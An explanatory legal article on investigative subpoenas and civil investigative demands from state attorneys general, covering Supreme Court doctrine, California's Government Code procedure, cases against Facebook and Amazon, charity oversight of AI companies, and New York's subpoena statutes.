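# Investigative subpoenas from state attorneys general to technology companies, and their legal limits

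## What an investigative subpoena is and how courts review one

An investigative subpoena is a government office's order requiring a person or company to produce documents, answer written questions or testify under oath before anyone has filed a lawsuit. State attorneys general, their states' chief legal officers, issue them mostly under state consumer protection laws, which prohibit unfair or deceptive business practices. Many states, including Massachusetts and Texas, call the order a civil investigative demand (CID) in civil matters. Lawyers call the recipient the target, whether or not anyone suspects it of wrongdoing. Exxon, Google, Twitter and the watchdog group Media Matters have fought such orders in court, and the AI developer OpenAI received several in 2026.

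A company can be required to hand over its records even if nobody has sued it, because American law treats finding out whether someone broke the law as part of enforcing it. The classic statement of this principle comes from *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a federal agency. The justices wrote that Congress relies on such agencies to find out "when and against whom proceedings should be set in motion". Courts cannot do this because they have no investigators and hear only the disputes that others bring to them.

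The order's demands can include papers, books, accounts, witness testimony, and interrogatories (written questions that the target must answer), according to *Gone Fishing?* (2020), Alexander Calero's guide for government lawyers in California. One Massachusetts CID sought information and a video deposition (recorded testimony under oath) from a subcontractor. The firm had spent the state's money on pandemic protective gear and delivered almost none of it, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's 2024 review of recent decisions.

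A judge approves a search warrant in advance on probable cause, meaning facts that make it reasonably likely that officers will find evidence of a violation. The officers then search at once, often without notice. With an investigative subpoena, the investigating office signs the order itself, the target collects its own records, and a judge becomes involved only if one side asks. A grand jury subpoena serves a criminal investigation, in which a panel of citizens decides whether to bring charges. Discovery is the exchange of evidence between the parties to a lawsuit, and the complaint limits its scope, whereas an investigative subpoena has no complaint to limit it. The limits on discovery can still be loose. After Pennsylvania's attorney general sued a company under the state's consumer protection and home improvement laws, a court allowed discovery about violations the office did not yet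 know of, but only as far back as five years before the complaint.

### From service to contempt

A subpoena that New Jersey's attorney general served in 2023 shows the usual process and how long it can take. It went to First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a religious nonprofit that counsels pregnant women and opposes abortion. The state had received no public complaints about the group, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's account of the case in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026). The attorney general cited the state's Consumer Fraud Act and other laws and demanded 28 categories of documents within 30 days, including records identifying most of the group's donors. His office later said it wanted to ask a sample of donors whether First Choice had misled them. The subpoena included two warnings that First Choice could be held in contempt of court if it didn't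 comply. Contempt is the offense of disobeying a judge's order, and a judge can punish it with fines or jail.

Those warnings were less immediate than they sound. The attorney general himself described his subpoenas as "non-self-executing," which would mean they create no duty to produce anything until a court agrees to enforce them. California has a similar rule. According to Calero, a public body there cannot enforce its own subpoena and must ask the superior court, the state's trial court, to compel compliance. The target can then appeal the court's order.

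A target that thinks a demand is too broad will normally send objections and then negotiate over dates, topics and whose files it must search. In the meantime, it can withhold the disputed records without penalty. The attorney general also has reason to negotiate, since the alternative is a lawsuit over the demand and a judge who may narrow it. The two sides often settle on a narrower request or a promise of confidentiality without involving a judge.

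If talks fail, the target can file a motion to quash, which asks a judge to cancel or narrow the subpoena. The attorney general can file a petition to enforce, which asks the judge to order compliance. First Choice took the less common route of suing in federal court, two days before its deadline. The attorney general then sued in state court, accusing the group of violating state law by failing to comply. That accusation is in tension with his argument that the subpoena imposed no obligation of its own. The state judge told the two sides to negotiate and had not ordered the group to hand over the material it considered constitutionally protected.

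Refusing to comply and waiting for the state to act is risky. In the Massachusetts case, the subcontractor wrote a letter declining to produce documents or testify but never asked a court to set the CID aside. When the attorney general sued to enforce it, the firm argued that Massachusetts courts had no personal jurisdiction, or legal power, over it. The judge held that the firm had lost this defense by not raising it in a motion at the start, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. So even when a subpoena is non-self-executing, the target may have to go to court to challenge it.

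Once a judge orders compliance, the target has a legal duty to produce the requested material, and it can be held in contempt only if it refuses after that order. The attorney general reviews the material and may close the investigation, negotiate a settlement or file suit. A target that complies can still raise its defenses in that suit. Calero cites a California hospital that resisted a subpoena from the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, arguing that an earlier settlement barred the employees' claims. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ordered the hospital to comply and left that argument for any later lawsuit.

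A subpoena can do harm before any court enforces it. In April 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that the demand for donor names burdened First Choice's freedom of association from the day the state made it, because donors had reason to fear exposure whether or not a court ever enforced it. The ruling let the group's federal suit go ahead but did not decide whether the subpoena was lawful. When other companies can bring such suits depends on standing and ripeness. A target with the money and will to litigate can delay production for years. Bloomberg Government's *NJ Pregnancy Center Renews Subpoena Fight Post SCOTUS Ruling* (2026) reported that in June 2026, more than two years after service, First Choice was again asking the federal trial court to block the same subpoena.

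### The constitutional test

If a judge reviews a subpoena, the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches and seizures sets the minimum standard for both state and federal investigators. Two mid-twentieth-century Supreme Court decisions define what that standard requires.

In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), the US Department of Labor had subpoenaed a newspaper publisher to find out whether it was violating the federal wage-and-hour law. The publisher argued that the law did not apply to it and that a court had to settle that point before enforcing the subpoena. As Calero recounts, the Supreme Court disagreed, likening the department's task to a grand jury's and holding that an agency may investigate whether a law covers a company as well as whether the company broke it. This removes the most natural objection for a company in a new line of business, that the law does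 not cover it. Ninth Circuit judges, for example, enforce a federal agency's subpoena unless the agency's jurisdiction is "plainly lacking", and a plausible claim to jurisdiction is enough.

*Morton Salt* went further. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection and antitrust agency, had ordered a group of salt producers to stop certain pricing practices, and a court had backed the order. The companies filed reports showing that they had complied. About four years later, the FTC demanded far more detailed reports, including a complete statement of prices and terms of sale since January 1944. Morton Salt and one other producer refused, arguing that the FTC had not accused them of anything and was on a "fishing expedition".

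The Supreme Court assumed for the sake of argument that the FTC was fishing for evidence, as the companies claimed, but still ruled against them. Courts may not do this, the Court explained, because the Constitution limits them to actual cases. If the FTC had asked a court to order the new reports, the court could properly have required some evidence of a probable violation, which the FTC did not have. But those limits do not bind an agency that has its own power to investigate. Like a grand jury, it can act on mere suspicion, "or even just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law.

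From this follows the test that courts still use. A demand is valid if:

- the inquiry is within the agency's authority
- the demand is "not too indefinite"
- the information is "reasonably relevant" to the inquiry

Probable cause is not among these requirements. The Fourth Amendment's text requires it for warrants, but the Court treated an order to produce records as less intrusive than a search and required only that the disclosure not be unreasonable. Also, an investigator who had to prove a likely violation before seeing any records could seldom investigate conduct that only the company's records reveal. The justices added that corporations "can claim no equality with individuals" in their right to privacy, since they owe their legal existence and many of their advantages to government. Corporations also have no privilege against self-incrimination. In 2023, a New Jersey grocery business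 that "gifted" cannabis with its brownies and cookies tried unsuccessfully to invoke that privilege against an attorney general's subpoena.

The best-known line in *Morton Salt* is that a demand may be valid even if it comes from "nothing more than official curiosity". That line is broader than the case required, because the FTC had a stronger reason than curiosity to ask questions. The salt companies were already under a court order for past misconduct, and the FTC had a continuing duty to make sure they obeyed it. State courts have nonetheless followed the decision's general approach. California's high court adopted its reasoning in 1961, and New York's courts apply a permissive relevance rule of their own.

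An investigation can be so sweeping and so unrelated to its proper subject that it exceeds the agency's power, though the Court declined to define that limit precisely. One of the salt companies warned that the FTC might next require car makers to file automobiles along with their reports. The justices answered that the law would stop the agency "considerably short" of that.

State attorneys general sometimes lack the authority to issue a subpoena. Michigan's attorney general wanted to investigate how the drug maker Eli Lilly priced insulin, but an appeals court held in 2023 that the attorney general could not use the investigative subpoenas in the state's consumer protection law. That law exempts conduct that a regulator has specifically authorized, Michigan's highest court had read the exemption broadly, and federal law authorized Lilly to make and sell insulin. By February 2024, the state's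 highest court had agreed to review the ruling. The ruling is hard to reconcile with the spirit of *Oklahoma Press*, which leaves questions of coverage for later. But an attorney general's power depends on the wording of the state's own statute, and a court can block an investigation at the outset if the statute doesn't authorize it.

*Morton Salt* is also why targets negotiate before challenging a subpoena. The two companies had denied that the FTC could issue any such order and had not asked it to narrow or clarify this one, so the Court refused to consider whether the order was too burdensome. A target that argues burden must show that it sought reasonable terms and present evidence of what compliance would cost.

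### Review before compliance

The salt producers also worried about the penalty of $100 for each day a report was overdue, because the government could let the sum grow while it put off suing. The Court did not decide what a company could do about this. Later decisions answered much of that question by requiring that a business be able to challenge a demand for its records before it is penalized for refusing.

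The leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). A city ordinance required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand. An owner who refused could be arrested on the spot and faced up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The Court struck down the requirement by a 5-4 vote. It held that, except in emergencies and similar cases, an owner must have a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before complying. The majority said an ordinary subpoena could provide that chance. An official can issue one on a simple form without probable cause, and an owner who suspects an improper motive can move to quash it. The majority expected few such motions because the grounds for granting them are narrow. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, thought a quick look at a guest register was reasonable without a subpoena or prior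 review.

*Patel* guarantees a hearing before any penalty for noncompliance, but the court at that hearing still applies the lenient *Morton Salt* test. A non-self-executing subpoena satisfies *Patel* almost automatically, because the recipient cannot be penalized until a judge has ruled.

Texas had a tool that worked differently. Under a century-old statute, its attorney general can send a company a "request to examine", and the company's managers must "immediately permit" him to inspect and copy its records. A company that refuses forfeits its right to do business in the state, and the responsible manager commits a misdemeanor punishable by up to 180 days in jail. The statute does not mention courts. In March 2024, Attorney General Ken Paxton sent such a request to the parent company of Spirit AeroSystems, which makes fuselages for Boeing's 737. He was investigating reported manufacturing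 defects, but he also asked for documents on diversity initiatives and pay.

Spirit sued, and Mark Lane, a federal magistrate judge, ruled for the company from the bench that October, according to The Texas Tribune's *Judge reportedly strikes down Texas law that Ken Paxton frequently uses* (2024). In December the district court barred Paxton from enforcing his requests to Spirit or sending it new ones. Law360's *Spirit AeroSystems, Inc. v. W. Kenneth Paxton et al* shows that Spirit then asked for more than $583,000 in legal fees.

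Paxton appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. He called the requests subpoenas, a label the judges rejected, and said that he nearly always gave companies weeks to respond. In *Spirit Aerosystems v. Paxton* (2025), the judges answered that this was his choice and he could reverse it the next day. They cited Annunciation House, a Texas nonprofit that Paxton had given one day to comply in February 2024. When it went to court within that day, he asked for an order revoking its registration and described the one day as a "matter of grace".

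Paxton also argued that a company could refuse the demand and raise its objections when the state sued to penalize it, which would make targets "put skin in the game". The Fifth Circuit rejected this argument too. A company that lost such a case would be penalized without a chance to comply after learning that the demand was valid, and few businesses would risk their existence on the outcome.

Even so, Spirit lost its injunction. On May 30, 2025, while the appeal was pending, the Texas Supreme Court decided the Annunciation House case. It held that "immediately" could not be read literally, and that a company may use an existing Texas procedural rule to object and seek a protective order before the deadline, and so contest a demand before any penalty applies. Federal courts must accept a state high court's reading of a state statute. On June 26 the Fifth Circuit held that the trial court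 had ruled correctly at the time, but that the new reading had cured the defect. It canceled the injunction, which left the Texas attorney general's power to demand records in place, and sent the case back, as both sides had by then requested.

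## California's subpoena power under Government Code section 11180

California's attorney general issues investigative subpoenas under sections 11180 to 11191 of the state's Government Code. Section 11180 lets the head of any state department investigate, and sue over, the business activities and subjects within the department's jurisdiction, along with violations of its laws, rules and orders. The attorney general has this power as head of the state's Department of Justice, whose jurisdiction includes antitrust and consumer protection law and, since January 2026, SB 53, California's safety law for developers of the most capable AI models.

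The wording of section 11180 dates from 1945. All departments rely on the same article, so judges have interpreted much of it in cases about other agencies, such as the state water board. Those rulings matter for the attorney general too.

### What the state can demand

Under section 11181, a department head may inspect and copy records, hear complaints, administer oaths and send written questions. The department head may also subpoena witnesses, papers, accounts, "tangible things" and any "writing" as the state's Evidence Code defines it, which includes email. Anything sought by subpoena must be "pertinent or material" to the inquiry. Section 11182 allows a department head to delegate these powers to the officers who run the investigation, so the attorney general does not have to sign each demand.

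Section 11183 forbids officers to divulge what they learn from subpoenaed private records about anyone's confidential business. An officer who does so commits a misdemeanor and can no longer act for the department in any official capacity. However, section 11181 permits the department to share evidence of unlawful activity with prosecutors and agencies in California, other states or the federal government if they are responsible for investigating that activity and agree to keep the material confidential. The department may also present the evidence in court. Under section 11180.5, agencies from other states and the federal government can help with the investigation at the attorney general's request.

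Section 11184 requires the state to serve a subpoena in the same way as a summons, the document that notifies a defendant of a lawsuit. If the state wants a company to testify, it must describe the topics "with reasonable particularity", and the company must choose and send the people most qualified to speak on them. Those witnesses testify to what the company knows or can reasonably find out, as well as what they remember. This helps an investigator who knows what happened inside a company but not which employees were involved.

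Section 11185 limits how far witnesses must travel. In the 2007 text of the article, a company with a California office may have to provide its witnesses in the county of its main office in the state or within 150 miles of it. Anyone who does business in California can be required to deliver documents to a county where the attorney general has an office, so a company can't avoid production by keeping its headquarters elsewhere. If a target neither resides nor does business in California, the state must use the slower procedures for taking evidence from out-of-state witnesses.

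The power can also reach records about people outside California. In *People ex rel. DuFauchard v. U.S. Financial Management, Inc.* (2009), the state's corporations commissioner suspected a San Diego debt-settlement firm of handling debtors' payments without a license. The firm refused to hand over records about its out-of-state clients, who made up most of its business. The California Court of Appeal ordered the firm to produce them, holding that the commissioner could investigate a California corporation based in California even where the conduct involved only nonresidents. The ruling is weaker support for demands about work done outside California, because the firm did not argue on appeal that the conduct took place in another state.

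### From refusal to contempt

If a target refuses to comply, the department head can petition the superior court. Section 11186 gives jurisdiction to the court in the county where the investigation is under way, or where the subpoena requires the target to testify or produce documents. Under section 11187, the petition must state that the department gave proper notice and served the subpoena correctly, and that the target failed and refused to comply.

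The judge must then issue an order to show cause, which directs the target to come to court and explain its refusal. Under section 11188, if the subpoena appears "regularly issued", the judge must order the target to comply and to answer any written questions "without objection". The California Court of Appeal noted in *State Water Resources Control Board v. Baldwin & Sons, Inc.* (2020) that "regularly issued" means the department followed the article's rules on subject matter, delegation, service and place. A target that disobeys the order to comply faces contempt.

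The remaining sections are mostly procedural. Section 11189 lets a department head petition the superior court in Sacramento for a deposition, even if the person to be deposed is outside the state. Sections 11190 and 11191 give parties to a departmental hearing the right to call witnesses and entitle witnesses to the usual fees and mileage.

### How a target can object

The article containing section 11180 does not provide for a motion to quash. Under section 11187, a target that refuses to comply because of an objection must state the objection, and its validity "shall be determined exclusively" in a proceeding that the department head brings to compel compliance. The state therefore decides whether and when the dispute reaches a judge. The target faces no penalty in the meantime, so the arrangement is consistent with *Patel*.

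Besides refusing and waiting, the target can produce what it does not dispute and offer the rest on condition of a confidentiality agreement. It can withhold privileged material, such as confidential communications with its lawyers, because California's evidentiary privileges apply in investigations as well as in court. Once the state files a petition, the target can oppose it, submit evidence and ask the judge for a protective order, which restricts what the state may do with the records. A target that wants a court to act before then might try a federal suit like the one First Choice brought, if it can meet the federal courts' requirements.

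Arguing that it did nothing wrong helps a company less at this stage. In a 1993 decision about California's public employment board, an appeals court said that judges should generally enforce a subpoena even if the target claims a defense to the charges, because otherwise targets could cripple an agency's case before the agency had decided it. Exceptions include subjects outside the agency's jurisdiction. The *DuFauchard* court did not decide whether to follow that ruling, because the commissioner had not raised the point in the trial court.

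A target ordered to comply with a subpoena can appeal, though this was once uncertain. One appeals court held in 1996 that an enforcement order was not appealable, partly because the main test of the subpoena would come in a later contempt proceeding. The court in *DuFauchard* disagreed, reasoning that an enforcement order settles everything between the two sides except whether the target obeys, and that a contempt judgment is not itself appealable. The Court of Appeal also treated such orders as appealable in *Baldwin*, where the trial judge had stayed the order until the appeal ended. A company that obtains such a stay can withhold its records during the appeal.

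Attorney General Rob Bonta has complained about these delays. He sponsored a bill on civil rights investigations that, as introduced, would have given his office physical access to private companies' records and overridden every evidentiary privilege. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *SB 761* (2023), supporters said that objections sometimes delayed investigations by more than a year, but that the office generally got the information eventually. If that is right, resisting a California subpoena mostly delays disclosure. The committee's staff called the bill an "immense expansion" of investigatory power and noted that, under the existing article, the attorney general could obtain such records only by consent or subpoena. The bill's author then proposed amendments to remove the override of privileges and require consent or a subpoena.

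### The concrete block investigation

The leading case on the article is the California Supreme Court's *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961). The attorney general, Stanley Mosk, was investigating whether makers of concrete blocks had violated the state's antitrust and unfair pricing laws. On December 14, 1960, one of his deputies issued a subpoena to Rocklite Products, a manufacturer, for specified documents from the previous 15 months. Rocklite ignored it. Six days later a judge ordered the company to explain itself, and on January 4 to produce the documents, but Rocklite ignored those orders too. The court then found the company and four of its officers in contempt, fined the company $500 and ordered the officers to jail until the company complied.

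Rocklite argued that the state could enforce a subpoena only if a formal hearing was pending, because the statute directed the attorney general to file in the county where "the hearing is pending". The justices rejected this reading because the article allowed subpoenas for investigations and inquiries as well as hearings, and many investigations never lead to a hearing. Rocklite also pointed out that the antitrust and pricing laws had their own provisions for obtaining evidence. The justices answered that those provisions applied only after someone had filed a suit under those laws, and that there was no reason to think the legislature had meant to deny the attorney general the general subpoena power before then.

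On the constitutional question, the justices adopted the reasoning of *Morton Salt* and its three-part test. They were not certain that the ban on unreasonable searches applied to such a demand, writing "insofar as" it "can be said to apply at all". They added that neither a corporation nor the person who keeps its records can withhold them by claiming the privilege against self-incrimination.

Rocklite still won, because the state had given the subpoena and the first court order to the company's sales manager without the notice that state law required when serving a corporation. The justices compared the order to show cause to a summons, since the court gains authority over the target through it. Without proper service, the judge had no power to issue the January order, and nobody could be in contempt of it. The company won on this defect alone, so the court did not need to discuss the constitution.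 California judges still treat the three requirements in *Brovelli* as the governing test. The current versions of sections 11184 and 11188 expressly require the state to serve subpoenas and orders to show cause like a summons.

### Subpoenas after the state has sued

*Brovelli* concerned an investigation in which nobody had yet filed a lawsuit, but the statute's wording suggests that the attorney general can keep issuing investigative subpoenas after suing. Section 11181 grants its powers "in connection with any investigation or action", and a subpoena may seek material pertinent to an "inquiry, investigation, hearing, proceeding, or action". In 1961 the list of matters for which a department head could issue subpoenas ended with "proceeding". The legislature later added "action", the usual legal word for a lawsuit, which would have little purpose if the power ended when the state filed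 its complaint.

A defendant could reasonably argue that once a case is in court, the state should be limited to discovery, which the judge supervises and on which both parties normally rely. Judges have said that an agency's investigative subpoena does not have to meet the relevance standard for discovery, so a state that could use both could seek evidence under a looser standard than its opponent. *Brovelli* gives this argument some support, since the justices treated the evidence provisions in the antitrust and pricing laws as the ones designed for pending suits. Neither *Brovelli* nor *Baldwin* resolves the conflict. The state's position is probably safest where it is investigating conduct or companies that its complaint does not cover.

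### Financial records in the *Baldwin* case

*Baldwin* shows in more detail how California judges apply the test. In 2016 a regional water board sent notices of violation to three companies, alleging that they had let sediment and polluted stormwater run off a large housing development in Lake Forest, in Orange County. The State Water Resources Control Board can impose penalties for such violations. That June it served its first subpoenas on the two companies that had signed up to the construction permit, and received thousands of pages. It then found signs that affiliated companies were paying the project's expenses and influencing environmental decisions, and subpoenaed them too.

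The new demands, which went back no further than January 2012, covered bank statements, loan agreements, audited accounts, sales projections and sources of credit. The companies objected that these records were private and had nothing to do with runoff. After seven months of talks failed, the board went to court. The trial judge ordered the companies to produce everything except their tax returns, and the Court of Appeal affirmed in January 2020.

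The judges accepted both of the board's reasons for wanting the financial records. The records could show which companies had controlled the project and so who was responsible for any violation. They could also help the board calculate a penalty, because state law required the board to consider a violator's ability to pay and to recover at least the economic benefit of the violation. The companies replied that the board could estimate that benefit from the cost of the pollution controls they had allegedly skipped. The judges noted that the law also covered other gains, and the board had suggested that the companies might have sold homes sooner by ignoring the permit.

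The companies also argued that their ability to pay would become relevant only if they raised inability to pay as a defense. The judges disagreed because the board had to propose a penalty in its complaint, before the companies raised any defense. They quoted a federal ruling that a subpoena can seek material about "a defense that may never arise". Under this generous view of relevance, an investigator can ask about a company's profits before establishing any violation. But the decision depended on a statute that made finances a factor in the penalty, so another department would need a similar connection between a company's finances and the law it enforces.

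The protective order went further than the confidentiality rule in section 11183. The board agreed to keep protected records out of the administrative record unless the companies introduced them first, and to refuse requests for them from the public or from parties to other lawsuits. The board could still use them to rebut a defense. The companies complained that the order's definition of protected material was too vague to cover all their financial documents. The board's representative had told the trial judge that it would "absolutely" cover them, which satisfied the appeals judges. The companies had the burden of showing that the protection was inadequate.

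When the companies appealed, court rules also required them to file a list of everyone with a financial interest in the outcome. They filed it under seal, but the judges unsealed it, holding that wanting to hide the ownership structure from the board was not a legitimate reason to keep the list from the public.

### Private information

California's constitution expressly protects privacy, which can make a subpoena harder to enforce than it would be under the three-part test alone. Under the California Supreme Court's decision in *Hill v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (1994), an obvious invasion of an interest fundamental to personal autonomy requires a compelling reason. If the invasion is less central, or if there is a real dispute about whether there is one, a judge weighs the competing interests.

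Medical records receive strong protection. In *Grafilo v. Wolfsohn* and *Grafilo v. Cohanshohet*, both decided in 2019, a state official sought patients' records from their doctors, and the Court of Appeal asked whether there was good cause to intrude on the patients' privacy. Good cause is partly a question of fact, so appeals judges ask whether substantial evidence supports the trial judge's findings on it. They decide for themselves whether a subpoena meets the basic constitutional standard, as the Court of Appeal noted in *Baldwin*. An investigator who wants medical records therefore needs evidence that the intrusion is justified, and a general wish to check for violations isn't enough.

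The companies in *Baldwin* also wanted a stricter standard for their financial records, but the judges refused to apply one just because a company had asserted a privacy right. They assumed without deciding that companies have such a right, noting a 1983 decision that corporations have none under the state constitution. After balancing the interests, they found that the board's need for the records, together with the protective order, justified disclosure.

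A company's files often contain other people's information, and courts' rulings on subpoenas for it have varied with how sensitive it is. In 1987 a court made a business turn over its complete customer list in a securities investigation, finding the intrusion on customers minimal. In 2002 another court enforced a subpoena for a property manager's rental records, including those of tenants outside the building under investigation. A technology company would likely have a stronger privacy argument for withholding its users' personal messages than for withholding its own financial records or technical reports.

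A statute that shields records from discovery in ordinary lawsuits may not block an investigative subpoena. In *Arnett v. Dal Cielo* (1996), the California Supreme Court held that such a statute did not prevent state investigators from obtaining peer review records, in which doctors assess one another's work.

### The petitions against Facebook and Amazon

California has taken two of the largest technology companies to court for failing to answer these subpoenas. The first case grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which data on as many as 87 million Facebook users reached a British political consulting firm through a personality quiz. Fewer than 300,000 people used the quiz, but the app could also collect information about their friends. Attorney General Xavier Becerra opened an investigation and sent Facebook a subpoena in June 2018. According to the state, the company took a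 year to answer it fully (Associated Press, 2019).

Becerra's office sent a second subpoena, along with written questions, on June 17, 2019. It asked for executives' communications about app developers' access to user data and about privacy-related news stories. In November the office petitioned the San Francisco Superior Court to enforce the subpoena. According to Security Magazine's *State of Calif. Investigating Facebook for Privacy Practices* (2019), the state alleged that Facebook had not even searched the communications of senior executives, including chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg, for relevant documents. WNYC's *California Attorney General Seeks Court Order* reported that a Facebook vice president disputed Becerra's account.

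The petition also made the investigation public. Becerra said he was disclosing it only because he had to make a public court filing. Targets that care about their reputation have a reason to settle a dispute before the state files a petition.

The judge never had to decide whether Facebook's objections were valid. After the state filed its petition, the two sides negotiated, and Facebook produced thousands of documents, answered the questions and made witnesses available, according to *Facebook hit with additional subpoena in California privacy probe* (Swift, 2020). The state had meanwhile sent a third subpoena in February 2020. Judge Ethan Schulman dismissed the petition without prejudice that August, 14 months after the second subpoena and more than two years after the first. The state was free to file again, but it said by then that there were no current disputes over the documents or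 answers, according to *Facebook satisfies California subpoena in privacy investigation* (MLex, 2020).

The Amazon case moved faster at the start, perhaps because people were catching COVID-19 in its warehouses. After months of informal requests, Becerra's office issued subpoenas on August 19, 2020, for details of the company's sick leave and cleaning policies and raw data on infections and deaths at its California facilities. On December 14 it petitioned the Sacramento County Superior Court to enforce them (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Becerra Petitions Court to Compel Amazon to Comply*, 2020). Becerra accused Amazon of missing several further chances to comply. Amazon said it had been cooperating (CalMatters, 2020).

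Eleven months later, Becerra's successor, Bonta, announced a judgment against Amazon that both sides had agreed to, subject to the court's approval. According to the California Attorney General's *In Nationwide First, Attorney General Bonta Secures Judgment Requiring Amazon to Comply* (2021), Amazon would pay $500,000, tell warehouse workers the exact number of new cases within a day, notify local health agencies within 48 hours and accept monitoring. The complaint accused Amazon of concealing case numbers from workers, which overlapped with the subject of the subpoenas. But Bonta's announcement did not mention the petition, so it is unclear how much the subpoenas contributed to the result or whether a judge ever ruled on them.

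### The separate power over charities

The attorney general has a second investigative power for supervising charities. Under *Government Code section 12588*, the office may investigate the "transactions and relationships" of charitable corporations and trustees to find out whether they are carrying out the purposes in their founding documents. The office can order any agent, trustee, beneficiary, corporation "or other person" to testify under oath and produce books, memoranda, papers and financial records.

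Section 12589 sets the procedure. The attorney general must deliver the order, or send it by registered mail, at least 14 days before the date for appearance. The order has the force of a subpoena, and the superior court can enforce it. Unlike the target of an ordinary California subpoena, any person "aggrieved by the order" can apply to the court without waiting for the state to sue. The court may change, suspend or postpone the order after a hearing and for good reason.

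This power matters for a company such as OpenAI, which a nonprofit foundation controls. Under section 12588, the attorney general can ask whether the foundation is pursuing its stated purpose, even if nobody has misled a customer, whereas an investigator using consumer protection law has to connect the demand to a possible unfair or deceptive practice. The office could also examine the foundation's control over the company. Because the section reaches any corporation or other person, the office could send an order to the company as well as the foundation. For example, if a foundation's founding documents committed it to developing a technology safely, the office could argue that the company's board papers and safety reports showed whether the foundation was keeping that commitment.

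The company would have some grounds for resisting. The inquiry must aim to check on the charity, so a demand for all of the company's technical records would be hard to justify. Section 12588 also lists narrower and more old-fashioned types of record than section 11181, which covers any "writing" and "tangible things". The terms "papers" and "memoranda" in section 12588 plainly include a report to the foundation's board, but a company could argue that they do not include raw computer logs. The attorney general could avoid that argument by also relying on section 11181, if the inquiry fell within the Department of Justice's jurisdiction.

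## New York's subpoena power and the grounds for quashing

New York's attorney general takes subpoena power from several laws, each aimed at a particular kind of wrongdoing, rather than from a single investigative statute like California's section 11180. The office sometimes cites two of these laws in one investigation. A target in New York can also take the dispute to a judge without waiting for the state to do so. Despite its name, the state's Supreme Court is the main trial court. The Appellate Division hears appeals from it, and the Court of Appeals is the highest court.

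### Three sources of power

The attorney general's broadest subpoena power comes from section 63(12) of the Executive Law, which covers "repeated fraudulent or illegal acts" in business. The attorney general can ask a court to stop such conduct and, while preparing to do so, may "take proof" and issue subpoenas, according to the text quoted in *Prestige Sewing Stores of Queens, Inc. v. Lefkowitz*. The "repeated" requirement is easy to meet because the section also counts conduct that affects more than one person.

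The illegality can be a violation of another law, so section 63(12) lets the attorney general's office investigate violations of statutes that don't themselves give it subpoena power. The office has used the section to investigate mail-order liquor, short-term apartment rentals and price gouging on meat during the COVID-19 pandemic. New York courts upheld the price-gouging subpoena to Tyson Foods in 2023. The office may also be able to use the section to investigate violations of the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI models.

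Section 349 of the General Business Law, the state's main consumer protection law, has its own subpoena clause. For nearly 50 years, it prohibited only deceptive practices. The FAIR Business Practices Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on December 19, 2025, extended the ban to "unfair" and "abusive" practices effective February 17, 2026, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

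This change widens what is relevant to a subpoena. While an investigator looking into deception has to connect a demand to something the company said or concealed, one looking into unfairness can ask what harm a product did, what the company knew about that harm and what benefits it expected, even if nobody made a false statement.

The original version of the new law would have let the attorney general act against conduct that was not aimed at consumers, but an amendment that Governor Hochul signed on March 27, 2026 restored the older "consumer-oriented" limit, according to the law firm Hinshaw's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment to the New York FAIR Business Practices* (2026). Private plaintiffs can still sue only over deception. The attorney general must normally give a company ten calendar days' notice before suing under section 349, up from five business days, but this requirement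 does not delay a subpoena. The act is also meant to reach out-of-state businesses whose conduct affects New Yorkers. Hinshaw expects considerable enforcement activity.

The third source is the Martin Act, New York's securities fraud law, which is also part of the General Business Law. Section 352 lets the attorney general investigate fraud "within or from" the state in the sale of securities or commodities. The office relied on the act to investigate what Exxon had told investors about climate change. A private company that raises money from investors can face the same kind of inquiry.

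The Martin Act is harsher on targets than the other two laws. Under section 352, a person who disobeys a subpoena without reasonable cause commits a misdemeanor. It is also a misdemeanor for an officer or witness in the inquiry to disclose what they learn from it, except as the attorney general directs. Section 354 lets the office ask a judge *ex parte*, without the judge first hearing from the company, for an order requiring documents and sworn testimony. The judge can freeze transactions in the same order.

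### Who goes to court, and what refusal costs

The New York attorney general can issue subpoenas without going to court, which lawyers call "office" or "nonjudicial" subpoenas. Under Civil Practice Law and Rules (CPLR) 2304, a recipient who wants to challenge one must first ask the office to withdraw or modify it. If the office refuses, the recipient can file a motion in the state Supreme Court to quash, modify or attach conditions to the subpoena.

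The attorney general can respond to a motion to quash by moving to compel compliance under CPLR 2308(b). According to the text New York courts quote, a judge who finds that the subpoena "was authorized" must order compliance and may add costs of up to $50. The rule also provides for a penalty of up to $50. The same judge often hears both motions together, because the office usually files its motion to compel as a cross-motion.

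For a large company, the fixed penalties for initially refusing a subpoena are trivial unless the attorney general is using the Martin Act. The main risk, as in California, is being held in contempt for disobeying a judge's order.

### How the Court of Appeals built the test

Judges draw the test for motions to quash mainly from four decisions issued over 27 years. Most of those decisions favor the investigator, but together they require more of the attorney general than *Morton Salt* requires of a federal agency.

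The first is the New York Court of Appeals' *La Belle Creole International, S. A. v. Attorney-General* (1961). La Belle Creole was a Panamanian company, run from Haiti, that arranged duty-free liquor deliveries for Americans traveling abroad. A New York firm advertised the service in local newspapers and handed out order kits, and customers mailed their orders to Switzerland. In November 1960 the attorney general served La Belle Creole's president, at a New York City hotel, with a subpoena for testimony and the company's books from January of that year. The attorney general suspected that the company was selling liquor without a New York license, but the subpoena referred only to "persistently fraudulent or illegal acts".

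The company argued that the subpoena was too vague because it did not say what was under investigation. The judges agreed that stating this in the subpoena was the better practice, but held that the omission did not make it void. The attorney general had to show only that the records were reasonably related to the subject of the inquiry and to its public purpose. Courts would be "slow to strike it down" unless the subpoena called for documents "utterly irrelevant to any proper inquiry" or was obviously futile. The judges quoted an earlier warning that investigations would be "paralyzed" if targets could litigate every question of relevance at the start.

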